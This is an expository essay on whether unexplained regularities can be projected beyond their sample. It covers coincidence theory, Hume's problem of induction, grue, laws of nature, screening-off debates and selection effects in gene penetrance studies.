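# Whether an unexplained regularity can be expected to hold beyond the sample in which it was found

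## What it means to project an unexplained regularity

An unexplained regularity is a pattern people have observed without knowing why it holds. Suppose researchers examine a sample of people and find that everyone in it who carries a certain gene also has anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. Nobody knows of any connection between the two. What should the researchers expect of the next carrier who comes to the clinic, of all the carriers in the city, or of carriers on another continent?

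The philosopher Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, uses a version of this case to argue that anyone who thinks the pattern is a fluke should not expect to find it outside the sample. Even if the researchers don't think it is a fluke, they may have reason to expect anaemia in the next carrier but not in every carrier in the city, or in carriers elsewhere. Suppose each carrier in the city has a 99 per cent chance of anaemia, independently of the others. Then the next carrier is almost certain to have it, but the chance that all of 500 carriers have it is less than 1 per cent. Carriers on another continent eat different food and catch different infections, so the researchers might learn little about them even from a complete survey of the city.

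A regularity is a pattern in observed cases, such as a correlation between two features, a constant frequency or a steady trend. The observed cases are the sample, and the unobserved cases that someone makes a prediction about are the target. Projecting a regularity means inferring that it also holds in the target. The same regularity can be safe to project to one target and reckless to project to another, so it makes little sense to call it trustworthy without naming a target.

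For every anaemic carrier, there is some story about how that person inherited the gene and some story about how they became anaemic. Together, these stories would account for each patient, but not for why the gene and anaemia go together. Bhogal sets them aside and counts only explanations of the pattern itself. The gene might cause anaemia, something else might cause both, or anaemia might be so common in that population that nearly everybody has it. In the last case, the prediction about the next carrier is still a good one, but the gene has nothing to do with it, and the next non-carrier will probably be anaemic too.

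A coincidence is a pattern that nothing explains as a pattern, even if each of its instances has its own cause. Bhogal, in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, gives the example of drawing a numbered ball from each of three urns and getting an 11 every time. The match is not a coincidence if someone heated the balls numbered 11 to find them by touch. But a match can still be a coincidence when its instances share a cause. In a case Bhogal takes from the philosopher Lando, a boy throws a ball too high, and it bounces off two balconies, striking the high A on a piano on each. One throw caused both notes, but the ball's exact path is a poor explanation of why they matched, because the same note could have sounded on both pianos in many other ways.

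### Unexplained and inexplicable

A regularity is unexplained when nobody knows an explanation of it, even if one exists. The eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. Anyone who traced the causes birth by birth would have taken the run for an enormous coincidence, but it had an explanation. Boys die in infancy more often than girls, and natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of the sexes at maturity, so it also favours a surplus of boys at birth. Arbuthnot couldn't have known this, because the theory of natural selection was more than a century away.

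People have relied on unexplained regularities for most of history, often with good results. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, points out that people preserved food by salting and drying it long before anyone knew of the micro-organisms that these treatments destroy. They also used maggots to clean wounds well before they knew that maggots hold back bacterial infection. Norton's most telling example is the electron's charge. Every reliable measurement of it gives the same value, and physicists expect the same of electrons nobody has measured, although they don't know why the charge has that value or whether there is a reason.

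Much of the dispute about unexplained regularities comes from confusing patterns that have no explanation with patterns we can't explain. Bhogal's argument supports only the advice not to rely on patterns that have no explanation. On that view, a person must believe that some explanation exists but need not know what it is. Advice not to rely on any pattern we can't explain is much less plausible, because it would have ruled out preserving pork with salt in medieval times, when cooks couldn't explain why it worked.

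In practice, people usually have only a hunch about how likely it is that a regularity has an explanation. Bhogal stipulates that background knowledge of the gene and of anaemia makes an explanation unlikely. Without that stipulation, a geneticist who knows how many genes affect the blood might well suspect a connection. But someone can be confident that an explanation exists and still have no idea of its scope, meaning the range of other cases to which whatever produced the pattern also applies.

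### How a projection fails

Sometimes the pattern arose by chance. Between 2000 and 2009, cheese consumption per head in the United States rose and fell closely in step with the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets. Anyone who compares enough series of yearly figures will find pairs like this, so the match is no basis for predicting bedsheet deaths from cheese consumption. If the link between the gene and anaemia was also due to chance, the next carrier has the same risk of anaemia as anyone else in the population.

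Other patterns are sample artefacts, produced by how the sample was chosen or observed and absent outside it. Norton repeats an old story, which Francis Bacon told in 1620, about a man named Diagoras. His hosts showed him tablets that shipwreck survivors had hung in a temple after making vows to the gods, and pressed him to admit the gods' power. Diagoras asked where the people were who had made vows and drowned. Every vow on display had been followed by a rescue only because those who drowned could not hang tablets.

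Medical genetics has real counterparts of the anaemia case, and in them the artefact is a matter of degree. Harmful variants of the gene HNF1A can cause an inherited form of diabetes that starts young, known as MODY. In *Reduced penetrance of MODY-associated HNF1A/HNF4A variants but not GCK variants*, researchers compared carriers whom they had found in different ways:

| Where the researchers found the carriers | Share with diabetes by age 40 |
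|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with MODY | 98% |
| Family members of those patients | 86% |
| Patients of one health system | 49% |
| UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers | 32% |

The people in the top row were recruited because they were diabetic, so all of them were certain to have the disease at some age. A doctor who told every carrier to expect diabetes by 40 would have been projecting the effect of how clinics select patients as well as the effect of the gene. The gene does have a real effect, since only about 6 per cent of the whole UK Biobank group had diabetes, and even the lower end of the rough 32 per cent estimate (95 per cent interval 17 to 55) is well above that. As the paper's title indicates, variants of another gene, GCK, showed no such drop outside the clinic.

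Even the broadest sample can misrepresent the population. Volunteers tend to be healthier than the average person, as the review *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity* notes, while clinics tend to see the severe cases. Harmful variants of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. *Response to Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting* reports that among UK Biobank carriers, 33.9 per cent of those with BRCA1 variants and 24.4 per cent of those with BRCA2 variants had developed cancer by 60. These figures are lower than the estimates from clinics, but women who died young of these cancers could not volunteer. *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers* describes a way to check for their absence. Men and women should carry the variants equally often, and in UK Biobank 0.38 per cent of men did, against 0.34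 per cent of women. If the difference is real (it was not statistically significant), roughly a tenth of the women carriers are missing. The researchers concluded that the true risk probably lies between the figures from families and those from volunteers.

A projection can also fail when the pattern is real, because its cause does not produce the pattern in the target. People at middle latitudes see the sun rise every day, and this is not due to luck or a skewed choice of mornings. Norton points out that beyond the polar circles, the sun sets in winter and does not rise the next day, sometimes not for months. The earth still turns, but its turning no longer brings the observer into sunlight. The gene might work in a similar way. Suppose it causes anaemia only in people who eat some food that everyone in the city eats. Then the projection would hold for the rest of the city but fail on a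 continent where people do not eat that food. This could not be detected from the sample, because everyone in it eats the food.

The remedies differ as well. Collecting more cases guards against chance, to a degree that depends on the size of the sample, but it does not help with an artefact if the new cases are collected in the same way as the old ones. Even the most careful random sample of one city cannot show what happens where people have a different diet.

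### New cases and new territory

Projecting a regularity to more cases like those in the sample differs from projecting it beyond the observed range. Norton takes an example from the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662. Until shortly before then, philosophers had believed, based on a great many trials, that a suction pump could raise water to any height. A suction pump fails above 32 or 33 feet, because the pressure of the outside air pushes the water up and cannot support a taller column. Another pump working at 20 feet would have been one more case like those already observed, but 40 feet was outside the observed range, and a million successes at lower heights would not have helped predict what a pump would do there.

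It is easy to see where the observed range of heights ends, but harder with swans. Europeans had seen only white swans until January 1697, when a Dutch navigator reported black ones in Western Australia. Whether an Australian swan counted as outside the observed range depends on whether a swan's colour varies with where it lives, which is hard to judge without some idea of what produces the colour. The lack of an explanation makes the prediction less certain, but it probably does more harm by making it unclear which predictions are the risky ones.

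### Hume's problem and the practical question

David Hume raised a more radical doubt in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Inferences from observed to unobserved cases, which philosophers call inductive, seem to rest on the assumption that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument that nobody can justify this assumption. Pure reasoning can't justify it, because nature could change without contradiction. For example, bread has always nourished people, but the next loaf might not. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far assumes the conclusion. Hume concluded that people infer future cases from past ones out of custom rather than reason. Some philosophers have proposed solutions, and a significant number think there is none.

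Hume's argument applies equally to every projection, to salted pork as much as to cheese and bedsheets, so it can't help us choose between them. Hume still made such choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that the *Treatise* also contains eight rules for judging what causes what, and that Hume thought a single experiment could sometimes be enough if the experimenter had carefully removed everything irrelevant.

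Even someone who trusts induction without reservation has to choose which regularities to project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, an entry on the twentieth-century American philosopher, contrasts two inferences of exactly the same form. Observing that a piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but observing that a man in the room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. Goodman sharpened the point by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green", we predict that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, but if we project "grue", we predict that they will be blue. Both predictions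 follow from the rule "expect observed patterns to continue".

The difficulty also arises in ordinary science. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares bismuth, a metallic element, with wax. Chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C conclude that all bismuth does. They should not draw the same conclusion about wax from samples that melt at 91°C, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Chemists can generalize about bismuth without knowing why it melts at 271°C, provided they know that samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. Philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge can always substitute for an explanation.

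Several kinds of evidence bear on how far to trust unexplained regularities. Philosophical argument can establish what someone who believes a pattern is a coincidence should expect of it, but not how many patterns are coincidences. Probability theory can quantify the support a sample gives, assuming the target resembles the sample in the relevant ways. Some regularities in the history of science held for centuries before anyone explained them and others failed without warning, but people remember the striking cases, so the history is a poor guide to how often each happens. Estimating that requires counts, which researchers have made by measuring published correlations again in new data, applying predictive models to new populations, comparing old trend forecasts with what followed, and checking AI models' test results against their behaviour after release. Even these counts cover only patterns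 that somebody thought worth publishing or relying on.

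## Arguments that a coincidence should not be expected to continue

Nobody expects cheese consumption to keep matching the number of deaths from bedsheet entanglement, and few people would think this needs an argument. Bhogal generalises this reaction into the principle that if we think nothing explains a pattern, we should not believe it will continue in cases we haven't observed. The principle concerns what someone believes, so it applies to the researchers who linked the gene to anaemia if they think the link is a fluke, even if they are wrong. Also, the more they doubt that the link has an explanation, the less they should rely on it.

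### The random screen

Bhogal borrows a more extreme case from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Ten times a second, a device picks a random colour for every pixel on a computer screen 800 pixels wide and 400 high. By chance, the screen seems to show a film in which a woman enters a house, walks to the stove and puts a kettle on. Someone who knows how the device works should expect to see a mess of coloured dots next, not the kettle boiling, because nearly all the pictures the device could produce are a mess. This is true however long the film has run and however sensible the plot has been.

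The case is persuasive but very artificial. The screen has 320,000 pixels, so the device makes 3.2 million random choices every second. After a minute of coherent film, no real viewer would still believe that the colours were random. They would conclude that somebody had rigged the device, and would then have good reason to wait for the kettle. The viewer in the story should expect a mess only because the story rules out this change of mind. The case therefore shows what follows from believing that a pattern is a fluke, but it gives no reason to believe that any real pattern is one. A long orderly run is usually a good reason to stop believing it.

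Bhogal also appeals to how scientists behave. In the same decade as the match between cheese and bedsheets, the divorce rate in Maine closely followed the average American's margarine consumption, and American imports of Norwegian crude oil closely followed the number of drivers killed in collisions with trains. A science that expected these matches to continue would be very strange. But a statistician with no views about explanation would also distrust them, because someone had to search so many series to find them.

 

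Stated this simply, the principle is false, as Bhogal shows with two counterexamples. If an oracle you have good reason to trust tells you that the link between the gene and anaemia is a fluke, but that by coincidence the next carriers will be anaemic too, you should expect them to be anaemic even though you think that nothing explains the pattern. You should also expect the pattern to continue if you learn that a demon who enjoys prolonging flukes will keep this one going. Bhogal therefore adds an exception for anyone with "special information" that the pattern will continue.

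The exception barely weakens the argument. You would believe the oracle even if you had never examined a carrier, so the prediction doesn't depend on the observed pattern. In the demon case, the pattern matters only because it determines what the demon will do next, and the demon's interference would explain the later cases. Researchers have neither oracles nor demons, so someone who thinks a pattern is a fluke can rarely use the exception.

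### Why a list of causes does not explain a pattern

Bhogal has a good reason for not counting separate causes as an explanation of the pattern. Suppose one carrier is anaemic because of a poor diet, another because of a bleeding ulcer and another because of kidney disease. A list of these causes contains no information about the next carrier's diet, stomach or kidneys, so it gives us no reason to change our estimate of that person's chance of anaemia.

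Saying in general which explanations to exclude is harder, but theories of coincidence give part of an answer. On the traditional view, a match is a coincidence when the matching events have independent causes. Lando (2017), in *Coincidence and Common Cause*, rejects this view because of cases like the two pianos, where one throw of a ball caused both notes. According to Lando, a match is a relation between events, so explaining why each note was an A does not explain why the notes were the same. That would require showing some relationship between the notes, and Lando thinks there is none, because an A on one piano does not make an A on the other more likely.

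Bhogal replies that the first A might make the second more likely. The high A is near one end of the keyboard, and a ball that had landed at the other end of the first piano might have been unable to reach the high A on the second. Even in that version of the story, the match seems to be a coincidence.

Bhogal's own theory uses two measures of how good an explanation is:

- **Precision:** of all the physically possible situations in which the proposed cause is present, the share in which it explains the effect.
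- **Robustness:** of all the physically possible situations in which the effect occurs, the share in which the proposed cause explains it.

Knocking a table with your knee is an imprecise explanation of a spilled glass of water, because many knocks spill nothing. The exact path of the ball is a very precise explanation of why the same note sounded on both pianos, since a ball that took that path would strike the same keys. But it is not at all robust, because a different throw might have struck two low Gs, and the actual path would not explain that match. The path is a better explanation of why a high A sounded on each piano, because there are far fewer ways for that to happen. In Bhogal's view, the match is a coincidence because we can explain the particular events fairly well, but our only explanation of why they match is far too specific.

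An example that Bhogal takes from Lando shows how a better explanation can remove a coincidence. Augie draws the queen of diamonds from a full deck. Hours later, Dylan draws the same card from the same deck. Augie's way of handling cards had left the queen sticking out slightly, which caught Dylan's eye. This explanation doesn't depend on the exact movements of anybody's hand, and it gives us some reason to expect the next player to draw the queen.

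In *Explaining coincidences*, De Rizzo (2021) doubts that robustness distinguishes coincidences from other matches. Suppose two photons travel through empty space at the same speed. We could explain the match by saying that one photon travelled at the speed of light and so did the other, or by saying that all photons in empty space travel at that speed. In De Rizzo's case, the two explanations fit the match equally well across all physically possible situations, but only the general one shows that the match is no coincidence. De Rizzo concludes that we should look at the lawlike connection between causes and effects, and at how it relates to the facts we want to explain.

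We don't need to settle this dispute to make predictions. We can predict how fast another photon will travel from the general fact about photons, but not from the two separate facts. The piano case is a little harder, because someone who knew the ball's exact path could calculate which key it would strike on a third piano. But the calculation wouldn't use the match between the first two notes, and that match would give no reason to expect a third A.

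### Explanations that stop short of the target

A pattern can have a good explanation and still be a bad basis for prediction. If the gene and anaemia occur together only because of how the researchers selected the sample, the selection explains the pattern, so the principle as stated so far does not rule out projecting it beyond the sample.

Bhogal deals with this by strengthening the principle: we should expect a pattern to continue as far as we think its explanation extends, and no further. Bhogal's example is another screen, which plays an ordinary film for the first five minutes after someone turns it on and then picks its colours at random. A viewer who knows this and has watched for two minutes should expect three more minutes of film and nothing coherent after that. The viewer should therefore make opposite predictions about the fourth minute and the tenth, based on the same evidence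 and the same explanation.

Bhogal's formal version refers to the extended pattern, which consists of the observed cases together with the target. If we think that nothing would explain the extended pattern even if it held, we should not expect the observed pattern to extend to the target, unless we have special information. Bhogal is asking the researchers to consider whether the larger pattern would be a fluke on their present view of the causes. They are to keep that view fixed, even though they would decide that the link was not a fluke if every carrier in the city turned out to be anaemic.

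In a passage Bhogal quotes, the philosopher White imagines a run of heads from a coin that we are certain is evenly weighted and tossed in the ordinary way. White argues that we have no reason to expect heads from any other toss, because a longer run would be just as much of a fluke.

The rules of good inductive reasoning are notoriously hard to write down. White (2005), in *Explanation as a Guide to Induction*, makes the broader claim that explanatory considerations are the key to sorting good inferences from bad ones. White considers stability the crucial virtue of an explanation. The coin shows why stability might matter. Even a fair coin's run of heads has a physical explanation, in the exact force and spin of each toss, but slightly different tosses would have broken the run. A two-headed coin would have produced the same run however anyone tossed it, and only the two-headed coin gives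 us a reason to bet on heads next time.

White applies the approach to several puzzles, including Goodman's "grue", and to the value of random samples and varied data. Stability could explain why varied data are valuable. If carriers are anaemic in both summer and winter, and whether or not they eat meat, then the explanation can't depend on one season or on eating meat. Whatever explanation remains is less easily disrupted by a change in conditions, and so more likely to hold for the next carrier.

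Everyday reasoning offers some support for White's claim. Weintraub (2012), in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, points out that most of us have seen many flames without feeling any heat. We still believe that all flames are hot, because we know that heat dissipates and that we were too far away to feel it. But someone who only sometimes gets a migraine after eating cheese can't suppose that they had a migraine the other times without feeling it, so they have to accept that cheese does not always give them one. In both cases the effect was often not felt, so a rule that merely counted cases would treat them alike. Weintraub is describing how people reason, and treats whether they are right to reason this way as a separate question.

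Another of Weintraub's examples seems to count against Bhogal's stronger principle. Suppose someone fills an urn by a random process, and we draw from it many times and get only red balls. We should conclude that all the balls are probably red, even though only luck would explain why they are. But suppose the urn holds ten balls, each chosen to be red or white by a coin toss. If we put the ball back after every draw and get red a hundred times, we can be over 99.9 per cent sure that all ten are red, but we have almost certainly seen every ball, so there is hardly anything left to predict. If we instead keep the balls out and the first nine are red, the chance that the tenth is red is still 50 per cent, so the principle gives the right answer about the ball we have not seen.

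### Laws of nature as explanations

If predictions need explanations that reach unobserved cases, laws of nature look like the ideal candidates. The philosopher David Armstrong used them to answer Hume's problem in *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983). Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, sets out the argument and then attacks it. Armstrong thought we could not justify going directly from "all the ravens we have observed are black" to "all ravens are black". He proposed going there in two steps:

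1. Infer the best explanation of what we have observed, which is a law that being a raven necessitates being black.
2. Deduce from the law that every raven is black, including those nobody has observed.

The deduction is beyond dispute, so the argument depends on the inference to the law. For Armstrong, the law has to be more than the fact that all ravens are black. That fact just combines the blackness of the observed ravens with the blackness of the others. The blackness of the observed ravens can't explain itself, and the colour of unobserved ravens doesn't explain it either. Armstrong therefore took a law to be a real connection between properties, which in this case forces every raven to be black.

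Beebee grants, for the sake of argument, that such connections would explain regularities and that we may infer the best explanation of what we observe. But we have observed only past ravens, and a connection that has held until now explains their colour just as well as one that holds for ever. A connection that has held until now doesn't imply that even the next raven will be black. Concluding that it will always hold takes an inductive inference, which is what Armstrong was trying to justify.

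Armstrong thought that the connections between properties could have been different, and even allowed for "cosmic epochs" with different laws, so it is hard to see why a connection could not lapse, as a defender of his might claim. A better defence is that an everlasting law is simpler, because a temporary one needs an expiry date and any particular date would be arbitrary. Beebee answers that "so far" includes no date. It leaves the future open, as many good explanations do. If Liverpool have failed to score because their striker Torres is injured, the injury explains their failure so far, and the explanation is no worse for leaving out when he will be back.

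The philosopher John Foster argued that a law with a time limit would be inherently puzzling, because nothing would make the moment it expired special. Beebee responds that this would puzzle only people who already expect laws to last, and a sceptic about induction has no such expectation. Preferring the everlasting law because it predicts more does not help either, since the sceptic's objection is to such predictions.

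Beebee's objection defeats Armstrong's argument as an answer to the sceptic, but it gives no reason to expect laws to change. "So far" is compatible with "always", and anyone who predicted a change next Tuesday would have to defend the choice of Tuesday. In the football example, we know roughly how the injury explains the lack of goals, so we know to stop expecting goalless matches when Torres returns. Without any explanation, we would have only the run of goalless matches and no idea what might end it.

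### Convincing a sceptic and having a coherent view

Bhogal assumes that Beebee is right, but thinks the sceptic sets the wrong standard. A view on which we can know about unobserved cases can be coherent and attractive on its own terms, even if we can't defend it using only premises that someone who doubts all induction would accept. Armstrong may have failed to convince the sceptic, but it is coherent to believe that the best explanation of a regularity is a simple, unchanging law. This belief also fits most scientific practice. The physicist Paul Dirac considered in 1937 whether the fundamental constants might change, but such suggestions are rare.

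Bhogal's argument ultimately targets Humeanism, a view named after Hume. Humeans hold that there are no necessary connections between separate events, and that laws of nature are just especially simple and informative patterns in the events that make up the world. They can reasonably deny that every regularity is a fluke, because large patterns can explain smaller ones. Suppose only 10,000 ravens ever exist, and all of them are black. A Humean who has seen 20 of them can expect the next five to be black, because the fact that all ravens are black would explain why those 25 are.

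This reply fails for the largest patterns, because no larger pattern explains them. Physicists believe that energy is conserved in every interaction, and this may be one of the most general regularities. If so, a Humean must say that nothing explains it. The stronger principle then implies that the Humean should not infer it from the interactions physicists have observed. Bhogal thinks this is a serious problem, because fundamental physics depends on such inferences.

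Schwarz, in *Do laws explain regularities?*, questions whether Humeans should accept that laws explain regularities, and has seen no credible argument that they should. But a Humean who denied it would need some other way to explain why the observed ravens are black. In an earlier paper, as Bhogal reads it, Beebee made the bolder claim that the order of the world is an enormous run of luck, but that we can still expect it to continue because we take ourselves to know that the world is orderly. Bhogal objects that learning it was luck should undermine this supposed knowledge. Once we know that a screen's colours are random, for example, the fact that most computer screens show orderly pictures gives us no reason to expect order from it.

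In the last paragraph, Bhogal admits to being a Humean, so the paper tries to find the best version of an objection to Bhogal's own view. Bhogal hopes to avoid the objection by rejecting the stronger principle for the most general regularities, on the grounds that they have a special status, while keeping it for nearly everything else. Bhogal accepts that this would take a substantial argument and leaves it to other work.

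How much Bhogal's principle rules out depends on what counts as an explanation. Weintraub finds "it is a law of nature" a feeble explanation of why objects fall. Newton's laws explain it much better, but people expected objects to fall long before Newton. If "it is a law" counts as an explanation, almost anyone who trusts a regularity can satisfy the principle by adding that some law must be behind it. If it does not count, the principle may forbid some excellent predictions. Physicists expect the next electron to have the usual charge, and they might still expect this if they became convinced that the value had no deeper reason. It seems more sensible to make an exception for the electron than to doubt its charge. But a link between the gene and anaemia is nothing like a fundamental regularity of physics, and Humeans and their opponents can agree that it needs an explanation.

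### Believing in an explanation without having one

Even the stronger principle doesn't require the researchers to know why carriers of the gene are anaemic. They only have to believe that whatever explains the link extends to the group they want to make predictions about, and the belief doesn't have to be firm. Suppose that 10 per cent of the population is anaemic, and that 99 per cent of carriers in that group would be if the link had an explanation that extended to them. Researchers who are 30 per cent confident that there is such an explanation should put the next carrier's chance of anaemia at about 37 per cent (0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 10).

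It is hard to decide how confident to be that a regularity will continue. A long run of anaemic carriers makes a fluke less likely, but it does not by itself favour an explanation that extends to the target over one that does not. Weintraub notes that if there were many ravens of other colours, but only black ones visited the places we go, we would still have seen only black ravens. We can dismiss this idea as implausible only because we already know something about birds. People who trusted suction pumps at any height were right that something explained the pumps' success, but without knowing what it was, they could not work out the height at which the pumps would fail.

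## Arguments that frequencies or local facts are enough

Many predictions seem to need only counting, although Bhogal and White tie prediction to explanation. An insurer can set premiums from accident records without knowing why some groups of drivers crash more often. In *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, Roche and Sober turned this idea into a precise claim about probability, which other philosophers have criticized ever since.

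### Joe's lung cancer

Roche and Sober give the clearest version of their example in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, a reply to one of their critics. Researchers examine a large random sample of people over 50 and find that 30 per cent of them smoked heavily before 50. Of those who got lung cancer after 50, 70 per cent had smoked heavily before 50. Joe is over 50 and was not in the sample. If all we know about him is that he got lung cancer after 50, we should be about 70 per cent confident that he had been a heavy smoker.

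Now we learn that if Joe did smoke heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober think this should not change our confidence at all. Let H be the hypothesis that Joe smoked heavily, O the observation that he got lung cancer, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. Their claim is:

Pr(H | O & E) = Pr(H | O)

The probability of H given both O and E is the same as its probability given O alone. Philosophers say that O "screens off" E from H. We got the 70 per cent by counting how many cancer patients had smoked, and learning that smoking would explain the cancer gives us no reason to revise that figure.

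In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might give people a taste for cigarettes and also cause lung cancer. If he had been right, smoking would not explain anyone's cancer, but 70 per cent of the patients would still have been smokers, and our guess about Joe would be the same. The difference would matter to a government planning a campaign against smoking because, as Roche and Sober accept, getting people to quit should reduce cancer if smoking causes it, but not if the gene does. People who quit because of a campaign are a new target for prediction, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone what will happen to them.

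Roche and Sober get the same result when the probability comes from a theory. Jack has one copy of a rare gene, and Jill is either his full sister or his daughter. The rules of inheritance give her a 50 per cent chance of having a copy either way. If we learn that Jack's having the gene would explain Jill's having it, we can infer that he is her father, but her chance is still 50 per cent. In both examples, every explanation under consideration gives the same probability, so learning which one is right doesn't change it. But neither example includes a serious possibility that nothing explains the pattern.

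### If the frequencies were a fluke

Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, bases an objection on the possibility that the correlation is a fluke. If smoking never causes cancer, cancer never causes smoking, and the two never have a common cause, then the correlation in the data was a huge fluke, and we should expect future smokers to get cancer at the same rate as everyone else. Joe's cancer would then be no evidence about whether he smoked, so our confidence that he did should go back to 30 per cent. Someone who gave the fluke a 10 per cent chance should therefore be 66 per cent confident that Joe smoked (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30), and should move up to 70 per cent on learning that smoking and cancer are causally linked. Climenhaga accepts that this difference shrinks as data accumulate.

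Climenhaga also argues that Roche and Sober's own statement E raises the probability that someone with cancer smoked, but this argument fails. It assumes that only smoking could have caused the person's cancer. Roche and Sober point out that, on this assumption, anyone with cancer must have smoked, so the probability is already 100 per cent before we learn E, and E cannot raise it.

An example that Sober made up has been used against the argument about flukes. In it, British bread prices and the sea level in Venice have both risen steadily for 200 years, for unrelated reasons. On days when bread cost more than its average for the period, the sea was usually above its average too, and any new sample of days from those 200 years will show the same pattern. Climenhaga replies that we can learn about the sea level from the price of bread only because we can work out roughly what the date is from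 the price, and that once we know the date, the price gives us no further information about the sea level.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify whom the prediction is about. Roche and Sober treat Joe as a random member of the population that the researchers sampled. A large random sample shows what proportion of that population's cancer patients smoked, whatever the reason for that proportion. A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, but a large one makes this very unlikely. If only 30 per cent of the cancer patients had smoked, a random sample of ten would include seven or more smokers about 1 per cent of the time. A sample of 200 would include 140 or more less than once in a billion billion billion tries. Climenhaga, however, is writing about future smokers, whom the researchers could not have sampled. If the link between smoking and cancer in the present population were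 itself a coincidence, the sample would still be a good guide to Joe, but not to the next generation.

Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, argues that even the prediction about Joe depends on an assumption about causes. If we learned that Joe was an extraterrestrial in a distant galaxy, we would stop using the figures for human beings, because whatever makes him smoke is probably nothing like what makes us smoke. Lange also imagines putting Joe in a group with people we already know to be heavy smokers. Nearly everyone in the group smokes, but this is no reason to think that Joe does. Lange concludes that we trust the frequency among people over 50 because we presume that it reflects how likely Joe is to encounter the causes of smoking, whatever they are, and how strongly they would affect him.

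We could do without this presumption if someone had drawn Joe's name from a hat containing the names of everyone over 50. Real predictions rarely involve such a draw. A doctor's next patient comes in for their own reasons, so the doctor has to judge whether that patient is like the people in the study. Lange is right about most predictions people care about, but the presumption is weak, because the doctor has to suppose that similar causes are at work but doesn't have to know what they are.

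Sometimes there are no frequencies to use. An experiment by Benjamin Franklin suggested that a charged hollow conductor exerts no electrical force on a charge inside it. Physicists already knew that a hollow sphere exerts no gravitational force on a mass inside it because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1767 Joseph Priestley inferred that electrical attraction weakens in the same way. Nobody had taken a random sample of forces and counted how many obey such a law. According to Lange, the gravitational result was evidence about electricity because the two results were alike and so probably had the same sort of explanation. Roche and Sober can accept this, since they say in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge* (2019) that they meant their equation to hold in many realistic cases where we have frequency data, and that there may be exceptions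 even among those.

### Explanations that steady a prediction

McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, defend explanation on other grounds, arguing that it can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change with new evidence. Their example is an urn of a thousand imaginary objects called x-spheres. Tom and Sally watch someone draw five blue and five red x-spheres at random, so both put the chance of blue on the next draw at 50 per cent. Sally also knows that x-spheres explode unless there are equal numbers of the two colours. The next ten draws are all blue. Tom has now seen 15 blue spheres in 20 draws and should raise his estimate. Sally can see that nothing has exploded, so she should stay at 50 per cent.

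In *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014), Roche and Sober reply that Sally's estimate is steadier because of what she knows about x-spheres, and that it makes no difference whether this knowledge also gives her an explanation. McCain and Poston answer that knowing what keeps the numbers equal is the same as having the explanation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "explanation". Both sides agree that Sally is in a better position than Tom, and she could not have reached that position just by watching the same 20 draws.

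A story that would explain a pattern if it were true is worth much less than Sally's knowledge. For example, if cheese gave people nightmares that made them thrash about and get tangled in their sheets, that would help explain why cheese consumption and bedsheet deaths rose and fell together. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, agrees with the spirit of Roche and Sober's claim and holds that a potential explanation is only a reason to look for evidence that separates it from its rivals. This seems right, and it is a useful warning because people can invent a story for almost any pair of trends.

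### Correlation without theory

In 2008 the growth of data sets led some people to think that science could give up explanations. In a *Wired* essay titled *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) argued that researchers could put vast amounts of data into computing clusters and let algorithms find the patterns, without any hypothesis about what they might find. "Correlation is enough," Anderson wrote. A blog post from the same month, also titled *The End of Theory* (2008), asked where those algorithms were supposed to come from. It objected that without constraints in the statistical models behind them, the patterns would be mere coincidences.

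Cabrera's *The Fate of Explanatory Reasoning in the Age of Big Data* discusses later versions of the claim, such as the writer Eric Siegel's remark that "prediction trumps explanation". Cabrera answers them with an argument from *On Divination*, a dialogue Cicero wrote around 44 BCE. In it, Cicero's brother Quintus defends the Roman practice of foretelling events from signs such as the entrails of sacrificed animals. The character Marcus doubts that diviners have been reliable, but he objects to the practice even if they have, and asks what the liver of an ox could have to do with the fate of an army.

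Cabrera argues more generally that it is rational to predict one kind of event from another only if a causal or lawlike connection between them is plausible given what we already know. The connection can be indirect or run through a common cause. We don't have to know what it is, since requiring that would rule out any prediction about smokers made before researchers had decided whether smoking or Fisher's gene was the cause. Cabrera does not settle how probable a connection must be beforehand, but mentions 10 per cent as an example of a low threshold and 50 per cent as a high one.

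A good test of the requirement is to apply it to people who relied on a pattern before anyone had found the connection. Doctors who linked smoking to lung cancer meet it easily, because smoke goes into the lungs. Medieval cooks who salted meat probably meet it too, because they could see that salt changed the meat, even if their ideas about what it did were wrong. But a surgeon who knew nothing about bacteria might well have thought that putting maggots in a wound could only do harm, and would then have had to ignore good results, because the requirement is only as reliable as the beliefs used to apply it.

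Even Cicero's example is less clear than it looks, because bad water might damage the livers of local oxen and also weaken an army camped nearby, and a common cause like that would satisfy Cabrera.

I think the bigger problem is that Cabrera applies the requirement even to nearly perfect correlations.

Suppose we think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that livers are connected to the outcomes of battles, and a diviner then uses livers to predict 20 evenly matched battles in a row correctly. Someone who was guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. If a real connection would produce such a record every time, the record alone should make us more than 99.9 per cent confident that the connection exists.

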